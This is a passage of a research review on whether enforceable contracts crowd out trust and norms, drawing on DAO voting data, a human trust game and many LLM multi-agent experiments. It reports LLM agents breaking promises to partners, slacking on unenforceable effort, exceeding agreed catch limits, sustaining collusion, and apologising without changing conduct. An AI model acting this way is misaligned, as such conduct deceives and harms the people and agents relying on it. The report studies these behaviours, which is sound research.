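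Members who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes while keeping the financial value of their tokens. This can bring better-informed people into decisions, but the same study found that the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 DAOs, or 81.3% of those it examined, and that delegation concentrated power further. In Uniswap, a DAO that runs a token exchange, the largest voter cast an average of 46% of the votes between September 2020 and April 2022, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025). Concentration gradually fell over that period but remained high.

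The websites where members choose their delegates may contribute to this. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that sites such as Tally let members sort delegates by voting power, by the number of accounts that had already chosen them, or at random, but gave little help in finding one who shared their values. A member who picks the delegate at the top of a ranked list adds to that delegate's lead without learning much about whether the delegate deserves trust.

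Insiders can also exploit matters that the voting program doesn't cover, even when it counts every vote correctly. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.54% of them, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide alone. It also cites research by Cong and colleagues, who found that people managing proposals traded on inside information and earned 9.5% more than the market.

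These findings don't show that smart contracts crowd out participation or public spirit. Someone with a few tokens has little chance of changing a result, and so little reason to study proposals, whatever technology counts the votes. Members also choose to join. Some may be unusually suspicious of institutions, others may be keen on collective projects, and many may only hope their tokens will rise in value. The figures include no comparison group of similar people in organisations that rely on ordinary contracts. For the same reasons, the rescue of Indexed Finance is not evidence that DAOs make people more vigilant.

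Voting figures are also a poor measure of norms. *Systematizing DAO Governance* warns that its measures don't capture the quality of discussion or the independence of delegates. A member who never votes might have stopped caring, or might read the forum every week and trust a delegate for good reasons. To learn whether members disapprove of insider trading, or of delegates who fail to explain their votes, researchers have to study what people say and do outside the votes that blockchains record automatically.

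### An experiment with automatic enforcement

Experiments can avoid self-selection by assigning people to contracts. In April 2019, Milosav and Nistotskaya had 950 Americans play an online trust game like Fehr and Rockenbach's, in which the first player could send up to 10 points and the second received triple the amount. In some pairs, an automatic contract prevented the second player from returning less than the first had sent.

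Without the contract, 85% of first players sent something, and the average was 6.2 points. With the contract, 95% did, and the average was 7.7. Milosav and Nistotskaya recognise that this doesn't show greater trust, because first players could not lose money under the contract. Second players returned an average of 35% of the tripled sum without the contract and 45% with it, although the researchers had expected the contract to make them less generous.

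The minimum return alone could explain this difference. In the invented figures below, the contract doesn't change anyone's generosity and only forces selfish players to return the minimum.

| Second players | Share of players | Return without the contract | Return with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| Fair | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | 35% | 45% |

The example's averages are almost the same as the experiment's. The real players varied more than those in the example, so generosity may still have risen, but the averages can't show that it did. For each extra point they received from the first player's stake, second players returned 1.37 points more with the contract and 1.08 more without it, but the contract required 1 of those 1.37 points.

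The result counts against complete crowding out. Second players under the contract returned an average of about 12 percentage points more than the minimum, although the game was anonymous and played only once, so they had nothing to gain by it. The experimenters set the minimum, so second players had no reason to take it as a sign of their partner's distrust. The stakes were small, though, at no more than 30 cents.

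In a later version of the study, Milosav and Nistotskaya (2024) suggest that automatic enforcement may differ from a fine because it doesn't punish anyone. Second players can then see themselves as willing cooperators, and so give more than the code requires. The idea has some merit, since a contract that makes a breach impossible can't put a price on it. But automatic enforcement also prevents second players from showing that they would have returned the minimum without being forced.

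The experiment compared automatic enforcement with no contract, so it can't show whether smart contracts affect people differently from ordinary contracts. A direct test would need a third group, in which second players could break the same promise but would probably have to pay damages. It would also need a final round with new partners and no contract, to see whether either kind of enforcement had changed how people behave without it.

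## How binding contracts perform among AI agents

Much of the early research on contracts between software agents used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Andreas Haupt and colleagues in which such agents bargained over one number in a fixed-form contract. Some contracts of this kind can rule out wasteful outcomes among rational agents, but Tewolde and colleagues note that they can divide the gains very unequally. In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), LLM agents used commitment devices to reach the best joint outcome in simple games, but did less well in a game whose conditions changed during play.

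### Contracts compared with repeated dealing

*CoopEval* compares contracts with three other ways to support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested six agents built on five models (Gemini 3 Flash appeared twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) and told each to maximise its own points. The agents played four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.
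- Three players choose whether to contribute to a public good.
- An investor and a partner play the game that resembles the trading game.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both get the lower one, but the cheaper seller receives 2 more and the dearer one 2 less. Each therefore wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.

With repeated dealing, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, agents changed partners every round but could see each other's recent record. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed one, and all of them voted on which to use. An agent could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

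In the table, 0 is what the agents would earn if they all defected, and 1 is what they would earn if they all cooperated.

| Support for cooperation | Average score | Average score after selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated dealing | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not measured |
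| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational agents, so the gaps between them reflect how well these agents used them. A contract leaves most agents little to work out, because once one agent has written good terms and the others have accepted them, cooperating is plainly the way to earn points. A reputation system requires every agent to judge a stranger's record, and these agents did it badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record at all.

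Contracts also moved points between agents. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues thought it was sometimes "overly nice".

The agents often mentioned trust in their written reasoning under repeated dealing and reputation, but hardly ever under contracts or mediators. We would expect this if contracts provide assurance, but it doesn't show that the agents had become less trusting.

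To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each agent and let the ones that earned more become more common. Cooperation became almost complete under contracts and also under repeated dealing, where nothing bound the agents. Without any mechanism to support it, cooperation started low and nearly vanished.

GPT-4o was the only agent that often cooperated without support, and selection worked against it both with and without contracts. Its cooperation may not have been goodwill, since it sometimes identified the better move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The agents that did well under contracts had all defected without them. A population selected under contracts would therefore probably stop cooperating if the contracts were removed. But selection would have destroyed very little cooperation that didn't depend on contracts, because there was hardly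 any to begin with.

### Promises and contracts in the same game

Contracts in CoopEval could cover everything that affected the agents' scores. In CT-Bench, the game that Wyse and colleagues designed, agents could make both contracts and non-binding promises.

Two agents cross a board of 16 coloured squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. An agent that reaches the far corner scores 20, plus 5 for every chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing. In the main version, an agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves in return for the same favour, then break the promise. Each agent had instructions to be selfish.

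Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, the models failed to make 32% of promised payments on average, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. A lack of chips may have caused some of these failures.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before play began. A code contract listed the squares that each agent would pay for, and a program made the payments automatically. A natural-language contract was for the same kind of exchange, but a separate language model read the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. In the third kind, a program transferred an agreed number of points when an agent finished.

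| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finished | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Code, covering squares | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural language, covering squares | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Code, sharing points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

Agents with code contracts for squares made 38% fewer unsecured promises, but broke about the same share of them. The contracts seem to have replaced some promises without making the rest less reliable. But if the agents used contracts for their riskiest exchanges, the remaining promises would have been easier to keep, which could hide a decline in reliability.

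Natural-language contracts came closer than code contracts to crowding out informal cooperation. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per agent, so the agents usually still needed help from each other. They proposed 3.0 further exchanges per game with code contracts, but 1.4 with natural-language ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with code contracts.

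Poor enforcement is unlikely to explain this, since the judging model wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves. The agents seem to have thought that their natural-language contracts covered more than they did. The result fits the definition of crowding out, because a contract reduced voluntary dealing in matters it didn't cover, but a mistake about the terms explains this better than a loss of goodwill does.

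On boards where only one agent could finish alone, code contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Without a contract, no model reached an arrangement that left both agents better off than playing alone, but with code contracts this happened in about 6% of games.

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with other models on the boards where each agent needed the other. Each joint score below is the sum of the two agents' average scores, out of a maximum of 140.

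| First mover and partner | Promises to GPT-4.1 that the other model kept, without a contract | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with a code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 130 | 120 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 100% | 134 | 120 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0% | 8 | 101 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 6% | 55 | 114 |

Contracts helped a lot with a partner that broke its promises and slightly hurt results with one that kept them. In the report's terms, contracts and a reliable partner were substitutes. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the loss with Haiku could be partly chance. Agents may also have negotiated contracts that covered too little and then not made up the difference informally, as with the natural-language contracts.

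### A loss that better contracts cannot remove

Better drafting would have solved many of the problems in CT-Bench, because a contract could list every square that mattered. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) studied problems that no drafting can solve in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*.

Suppose a contract with a *t* of 7 already makes the bearing supplier deliver honestly, so each side earns 10. Half of all crates have a rough journey, where careless packing costs the buyer 3 in damaged bearings and careful packing costs the supplier 1. On smooth journeys, careful packing wastes 1. The supplier knows which kind of journey to expect, but nobody can prove afterwards how rough it was or how the supplier packed the crate.

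A selfish supplier always packs carelessly, because any payment the contract can require is the same whether or not it packs with care. On rough journeys, careless packing lowers the two sides' combined earnings from 19 to 17. Averaged over all orders, they lose 1 per order, and larger damages for soft steel won't reduce that loss.

To state the general result, let ω be the situation the agents are in, such as a rough or a smooth journey. A contract *M* must apply the same rule to all situations that it can't tell apart. Let *W\**(ω) be the most the agents could earn in total, and let *W*ₘ(ω) be the total in the best outcome that is stable among selfish agents under *M*. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing only its own conduct. The cooperation gap is

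Δ(*M*) = average over ω of [*W\**(ω) − *W*ₘ(ω)]

The theorem states that Δ(*M*) > 0 for every contract the agents could write, if the contracts available to them meet a condition called strict incontractibility. Huang and colleagues also give a minimum size for the gap:

Δ(*M*) ≥ *p* × γ

where *p* is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss from any outcome that falls short of the best. In the packing example, *p* is 0.5 and γ is 1 (the waste from careful packing on a smooth journey), so the gap must be at least 0.5. It is actually 1.

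Strict incontractibility means that, under any contract, there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome isn't stable among selfish agents. The theorem's loss follows almost immediately from this condition. More informatively, Huang and colleagues prove that the condition holds in two cases. In one, the available evidence looks the same whether or not an agent has shirked, as with the packing. In the other, penalties are capped below the gain from cheating. The theorem doesn't apply if a contract can cover everything, or if it can impose unlimited payments that depend on the right facts.

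Agents that care about each other can make up for what a contract leaves out. In the model, a prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. On a rough journey, careful packing lowers the supplier's payoff by 1 but raises the total by 2, so the supplier packs carefully if λ is above 0.5. On a smooth journey, it still doesn't pack carefully. The contract doesn't have to describe the difference between the two journeys, as long as the supplier can recognise it. But Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that a single defector can cause cooperation to collapse.

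λ is a fixed number in this model, and the contract has no effect on it. Crowding out would mean that λ falls when the contract arrives. If the clause about soft steel lowered the supplier's λ from 0.6 to 0.4, careful packing would stop. The theorem therefore helps to explain why crowding out would be costly, but it can't tell us whether contracts cause it.

### Games with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on five models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both cooperate, but defecting is safer. They presented the games as stories, including one in which two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud.

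In the hidden-effort version, each player also chooses high or low effort, and no contract can refer to that choice. Suppose mutual cooperation was originally worth 12 to each player and mutual defection was worth 0. Two cooperators who both choose high effort now get 10 each. If only one does, it gets 7 and the other gets 12. If neither does, they get 6 each. Even under a contract that forces both to cooperate, each player would prefer to choose low effort while the other chooses high.

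Huang and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. Some pairs had no agreement, some negotiated for up to five turns knowing that nothing would enforce the result, and the rest negotiated in the same way knowing that a program would enforce it. Most often, the program changed a player's choice to cooperation but did not change the player's effort. The table shows the percentage of hidden-effort games that reached the best possible total.

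| Game and instruction | No agreement | Unenforced agreement | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt, selfish | 15.1 | 16.7 | 32.1 |
| Stag Hunt, prosocial | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

This measure overstates the selfish agents' failure. If one cooperator in the example slacks, the total falls only from 20 to 19, but the game counts as a complete failure. Under enforced code, selfish agents earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without an agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87% in the Stag Hunt. Still, selfish agents clearly shifted from defecting to slacking on effort. Under enforced code, they cooperated in 82% of Prisoner's Dilemma games and 98% of Stag Hunt games, far more often than they reached the best total.

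Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosociality are substitutes when a contract can cover everything and complements when it can't. In the original games, which had no hidden effort, prosocial agents under enforced code beat selfish ones by 16 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. With hidden effort, the gap was about 60 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in the Stag Hunt.

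These results show that prosociality remains valuable under an incomplete contract, but not that the two are complements in this report's sense. In the hidden-effort Prisoner's Dilemma, telling agents to be prosocial added 99.5 points without an agreement and 61 with enforced code, so even an incomplete contract lowered the value of prosociality. Prosocial agents already did almost perfectly without a contract, so the experiment could hardly have shown a contract raising that value. In Bartling and colleagues' markets, by contrast, people's trust was worth more under stronger enforcement.

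### Rules for a shared lake

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 longer games in which five agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 tons. Each month the agents chose their catches, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit. Fishing ended for good if the stock fell below 5 tons. The best sustainable plan was for each agent to take 10 tons a month, which left 50 tons to grow back to 100. The agents could adopt a rule if three of the five voted for it. In another version, the growth rate varied at random, so the agents couldn't write a rule that set the right catch in advance.

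With steady growth, "no more than 10 tons each" would have been a complete contract, but the agents often set much lower caps. A cap of 5 tons each would leave 75 tons in the lake. That stock would double to 150, but the lake holds only 100, so the group would give up 25 tons a month for no benefit. The agents rarely corrected such mistakes, renegotiating provably inefficient enforced contracts in only 12.2% of rounds.

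As a result, enforced contracts lowered the group's total catch by about 28 tons compared with no contract when growth was steady, while unenforced agreements raised it by about 32 tons. A cap that is too strict may do less harm if it is unenforced, because agents can exceed it. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, averaged over all the contract conditions.

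Selfish agents tried to take more than the rules allowed in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts and 38.7% under unenforced ones. If enforcement had weakened their restraint, they might have tried more often under enforced contracts. But the comparison is a poor measure of restraint, because under enforced contracts the program cut any excessive catch down to the cap, so agents had less reason to try.

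Enforcement worked much better against a determined cheat. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study of a similar fishing game, added one greedy outsider to groups of LLM agents. The fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent this. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later worked less well, perhaps because neither replaced the lost fish in time for them to breed.

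Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The study concludes that formal enforcement works because it doesn't depend on the outsider responding to social pressure. Enforcement still depends on the other agents voting to use it, so a group unwilling to sanction anyone would gain nothing from the rule.

### Agents without a selfish or prosocial instruction

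Agents that weren't told to be selfish or prosocial provide the most relevant evidence on crowding out, because their prompts didn't specify how much to care about the other player. Huang and colleagues' results for these agents in the hidden-effort games are below, again as the percentage of games that reached the best total.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: none | Unenforced | Enforced code | Stag Hunt: none | Unenforced | Enforced code |
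|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 92.7 | 86.0 | 34.7 | 89.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 2.7 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.0 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 23.3 | 94.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 | 59.3 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| Average | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 28.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 |

Enforced and unenforced agreements were both far better than none, but enforcement added nothing on average. In nine of the ten comparisons, the model did better with an unenforced agreement. The exception was Grok in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is why the two averages for that game are so close.

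Crowding out could produce this pattern. In the Stag Hunt, high effort was voluntary, and the two players chose it less often when a program enforced the rest of the agreement. But agents instructed to be selfish did better on average under enforcement. Falk and Kosfeld's compulsory minimum had similarly mixed effects on selfish and generous people.

However, the margins of error for individual models are mostly between 10 and 30 percentage points. The two kinds of agreement may also have differed in more than enforcement. Agents that expected a program to carry out their agreement could have negotiated different terms. Huang and colleagues did not measure how faithfully the code matched the text, so the program might have changed what the agreement meant. One of their sample prompts includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", but they don't indicate which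 kind of agreement it accompanied. If only agents with unenforced agreements received that instruction, it could explain why they made more effort.

The agents also didn't play another round after enforcement ended, or meet new partners without a contract. So even if enforcement reduced their effort, we can't tell whether it changed anything beyond that one game.

The success of the unenforced agreements is puzzling. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's λ from how it played the original games, with no agreement and no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. Four of the five estimates were at or near zero, which means those models played as if they cared only about themselves. GPT-4o's was at least 4.1, but its λ is hard to measure because it played more randomly than the others. An unenforced agreement gives a selfish agent no reason to make a high effort, yet most of these agents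 made one. Either the prompt told them to keep their word, or making an agreement changed how they treated the other player. If the second explanation is right, λ is not a fixed trait of a model, and agreements can crowd cooperation in as well as out.

If the differences between enforced and unenforced agreements are real, whether enforcement helps overall depends on how many agents are selfish. In the Stag Hunt, enforcement raised the success rate of selfish pairs by 15.4 points and lowered that of uninstructed pairs by 12.0. In a mix of the two, unenforced agreements would do better overall if fewer than about 44% of the pairs were selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would do better only if fewer than about 5% were.

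## Whether AI agents have trust and norms to lose

In the Stag Hunt, LLM agents that weren't instructed to be selfish or prosocial put in less voluntary effort when a program enforced the rest of their agreement. People might have done the same because they felt less guilty about slacking, resented the program or learned less about each other. It isn't obvious that an LLM agent does any of these things, but each mechanism of crowding out requires something different of an agent, and some require very little.

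### What each mechanism requires

Selection requires only that owners keep, copy or retrain agents according to what they earn. The agents could be fixed programs with no memory.

A better fallback matters only to an agent that weighs future earnings. An agent created for a single order has none of its own, but the firm that created it can tell it to protect the firm's later profits. The agent must then be able to work out what a breach would cost the firm. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had small Qwen 2.5 models play ten-round public good games. The models cooperated more when the game might go on indefinitely than when they knew its length, but they did not defect in a known last round. Teo concludes that they responded to the general type of game and did not reason back from its end. An agent in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*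 (2025) did consider the end of the game, and kept all its tokens in the last round because there were "no more opportunities for future cooperation or punishment".

Lost information can affect trust only if an agent remembers how its partners behaved and revises its opinion of them. Teo found no sign of such revision between rounds, but larger models seem capable of it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used an escape game with teams of four. Each agent knew the answer to one puzzle, and the team escaped if one of them volunteered the full password. A wrong password killed the volunteer, and checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin. One teammate was a script that always answered correctly. Four of the six models tested made roughly 60–85% fewer checks when they remembered earlier games than when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash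 barely changed. Checking rose again if the script started to give wrong answers.

Chen's agents all wanted the same outcome, so they were learning whether a teammate was competent. Trusting a supplier that could gain by cheating may be harder. A buyer also has to give less credit for a delivery that a contract forced. Suppose an LLM buyer in the five-deal example counts all honest deliveries equally. After five enforced deals, it would trust its supplier as much as after five unsecured ones, so it would place the final unsecured order and get 3 on average, less than the 4 from staying out. The contract would have increased its trust, and that trust would have cost it money. This mistake is plausible, given how badly the agents in CoopEval judged strangers' records.

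The human-like mechanisms require more of an agent. A penalty can weaken its motive to keep its word only if it has one, and control can offend it only if it infers distrust from a clause and behaves worse as a result. An LLM might imitate both reactions, since it learned from text in which people show them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses the term "emulated stake" for cases where a model's training leads it to act, without being instructed to, as though something mattered to it. It cites an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting. Models sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot carried the voter's name or the vote would count in a performance review, and five of the six models responded to this kind of social pressure.

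### Responses to money, rules and appeals

*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such responses in 104 simulated people with different incomes and personalities. The agents rated their willingness to help, donate, recycle and do three other good deeds. Adding a rule or penalty to the prompt raised the ratings most consistently across five models. Moral appeals raised them less consistently, and money had mixed effects on the agents, though it worked well on human participants.

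In the recycling scenario, several models became slightly less willing to recycle after an intervention. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the intervention may have provoked resistance or reduced inner motivation, which would be crowding out. But they also think willingness was already high, which would have left it little room to rise. The ratings were stated intentions from models that are now old, and the experiment did not test what happened after an intervention ended.

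Promised rewards have little effect when researchers measure models' work instead of their intentions. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 LLMs tasks such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles, and found that offering money had no detectable effect on accuracy. This may not be surprising, since a model has no use for money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) instead offered seven models outcomes that the models had ranked highly.

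Researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings they inferred from these choices predicted about 94% of the model's other choices. They then asked the model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome to the work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models were capable of better work, since work written after a direct appeal to work hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work written without the appeal. Work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated consequence.

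*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five older models. Promising $1,000 for a task made the models more likely to choose it but did not reliably improve their work, while calling a task meaningless made their work worse.

These results make it less likely that an LLM weighs a fine against its guilt, as the supplier's manager did in the earlier example. It may still weigh points in a game, because the prompt often tells it to maximise them. A contract also adds wording, which clearly affects how well models work. A clause about damages might make an order resemble the commercial disputes in a model's training data, in which each side does only what the contract requires. This framing explanation fitted many of the human studies, and it could also account for the lower effort in the Stag Hunt. Researchers could test it by adding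 a clause that changes no payoffs.

### Three tests for a norm

Norms may be easier to detect than motives, because they show in how a group behaves. Anagnou and Salge define a norm without referring to feelings or beliefs, and propose three tests for it. Suppose the suppliers' agents in a market usually warn buyers early about delays. To find out whether this is a norm, an experimenter would check that:

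1. The suppliers' conduct has become more alike over time.
2. Early warnings stop when the agents lose the means to reward or punish each other, for example because buyers can no longer drop a supplier or tell others about it.
3. Different markets with similar starting conditions settle on different practices, such as a day's notice in one and a week's in another.

High-speed trading fails the third test. Trading firms affect each other's profits, but in every market with the same design they end up racing to trade as fast as possible, so the design determines the outcome and the firms have no collective choice to make.

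The second test can be hard to interpret. If early warnings continue after the sanctions end, the agents may have kept a habit that the sanctions once supported, as people do with norms they have internalised. Anagnou and Salge count that as a norm. But the habit may instead come from the model's training, in which case the agents would have warned buyers even if no buyer had ever reacted. A second market that never had sanctions would help distinguish these explanations.

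A contract can make the loss of a norm hard to see. If a supplier has to pay damages for late warnings, buyers have less reason to complain or drop the supplier, and may lose the habit of doing either. Warnings would still arrive on time until the contract ended.

Experimenters have often supplied the goals behind the norms they observe. In one study that Anagnou and Salge discuss, pairs of agents from a population of 24 gained points for choosing the same name for an object and lost points for choosing different ones. The population settled on a shared name, which varied between runs, so the norm passed all three tests. The result shows that LLMs can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form on their own. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told only to "get a good deal", which may also try to help the supplier's agent.

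Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, came closer to this situation by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents fished a shared lake and could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. Depending on the condition, they could also see how well others were doing, vote each round on a norm written in ordinary language, or do both. A community survived until the fish ran out or an agent starved. Without voting or information about others' success, communities lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Information alone raised this to 17.6 rounds and voting alone to 27.1. With voting alone, GPT-4o's communities lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the other two models lasted 32.3.

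An explicit norm therefore helped some models a great deal. But the agents could punish each other in every version, so the comparison doesn't show whether their norms depended on punishment. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through another simulation, and cooperation collapsed, but those agents followed fixed formulas and did not use an LLM.

### Which models join and pay for enforcement

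*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, and had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The prompt explained the rules but didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

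| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

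Joining the group with sanctions was a poor predictor of cooperation. o3-mini with medium reasoning joined every time but contributed only slightly more than half its tokens. Unlike people, the models that cooperated most enforced cooperation with rewards and hardly ever punished.

A court that makes cheats pay damages doesn't reward good conduct. If contracts led agents like Llama's to stop rewarding each other, the court would not replace those rewards, but agents like o1-mini had little informal enforcement to lose. These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

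Models also differ in how well they use punishment. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a giving game, and the highest earners survived into the next generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned somewhat more when they could spend resources to punish others. Anagnou and Salge report that Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town did not change how the sanctioned agents later behaved, though the researchers were comparing sanctions with a preventive system they had helped design.

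### New names, copies, readable code and erasable memory

A software agent that cheats may be able to return under a new name. In the repeated trading game, a supplier with a *d* of 0.6 gains 6 by cheating and loses future orders worth 9. If it can come back in the next round as a newcomer and get orders immediately, it loses nothing. Buyers could deter cheating by refusing to order from newcomers for at least three rounds, but this would also hurt honest newcomers.

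A platform could instead charge for each new identity. The fee would have to be at least 10, because the supplier would pay it a round later and so treat a fee of 10 as a loss of only 6. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that AI research could help with reputation platforms and with verifying who an agent is. Requiring verified identities would be a formal rule that strengthens informal enforcement. If new identities are free and newcomers get orders at once, there is little reputation for contracts to crowd out.

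Copies of a model may share a disposition, so buyers can learn about one copy from another. Testing one copy over five unsecured deals costs 17.5, but if 1,000 buyers dealing with copies of the same supplier split that cost, each would pay less than 0.02. Buyers could then keep nearly all their deals under contract and still learn how the supplier behaves without one. However, copies with different instructions can behave very differently, as the selfish and prosocial agents in Huang and colleagues' games did. And if copies do share a disposition, buyers who misjudge one copy will misjudge the others too.

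Some agents can prove what they will do by showing their code. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes program games, in which agents submit programs to act on their behalf. If the supplier's program never orders the cheaper steel, a buyer who can read it will know that even when there is a contract. This works for short programs, but Anagnou and Salge note that an LLM's internals are too complex to map directly onto its behaviour. A supplier might use a short program to choose the steel and an LLM for everything else, and the buyer would still have to judge the LLM by its conduct.

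An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns during a contract exists only in its memory or other text it can read, unless a developer later trains the model on the results. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that LLM agents kept a joint habit they had formed under a reward after the reward ended, but lost it when their memory was wiped. An owner could therefore undo crowding out that is stored in an agent's memory by clearing that memory, though this would also erase what the agent knew about its partners. Clearing the memory would not undo crowding out that worked through training or selection.

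### A three-phase experiment

To test for crowding out, groups of buying and supplying agents could play the trading game in three phases. In the first phase, nothing enforces delivery. In the second, a supplier that cheats pays a *t* of 7. In the third, enforcement ends, and agents deal with both old and new partners. In every phase, some orders run late, and the supplier can pay 1 to warn the buyer, which saves the buyer 3. The contract never covers these warnings.

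A control group plays the same number of rounds without enforcement. Suppose buyers place 60% of possible orders in the first phase and 50% in the third, while buyers in the control group go from 60% to 70%. The loss from enforcement is then 20 points, because it includes both the 10-point drop and the 10-point growth in trust that would have happened without enforcement.

Several details could affect the result:

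- The agents must cooperate at least some of the time in the first phase, or they will have nothing to lose. For models like the recent ones in CoopEval, this may take repeated dealing or unenforced agreements.
- Some groups should begin with enforcement, since an opening phase of voluntary cooperation may protect agents' trust.
- The prompts should be identical except for the enforcement rule, and should not tell agents to be selfish or to keep their word.
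- Agents should not know when the last phase will end, or some will defect for that reason alone.
- The main measures should be orders, deliveries and warnings. Anagnou and Salge caution that LLM agents may apologise for a breach and promise to change without changing what they do.

With a few variations, the same design could help to tell the mechanisms apart:

| Mechanism | Variation | Result that would support it |
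|---|---|---|
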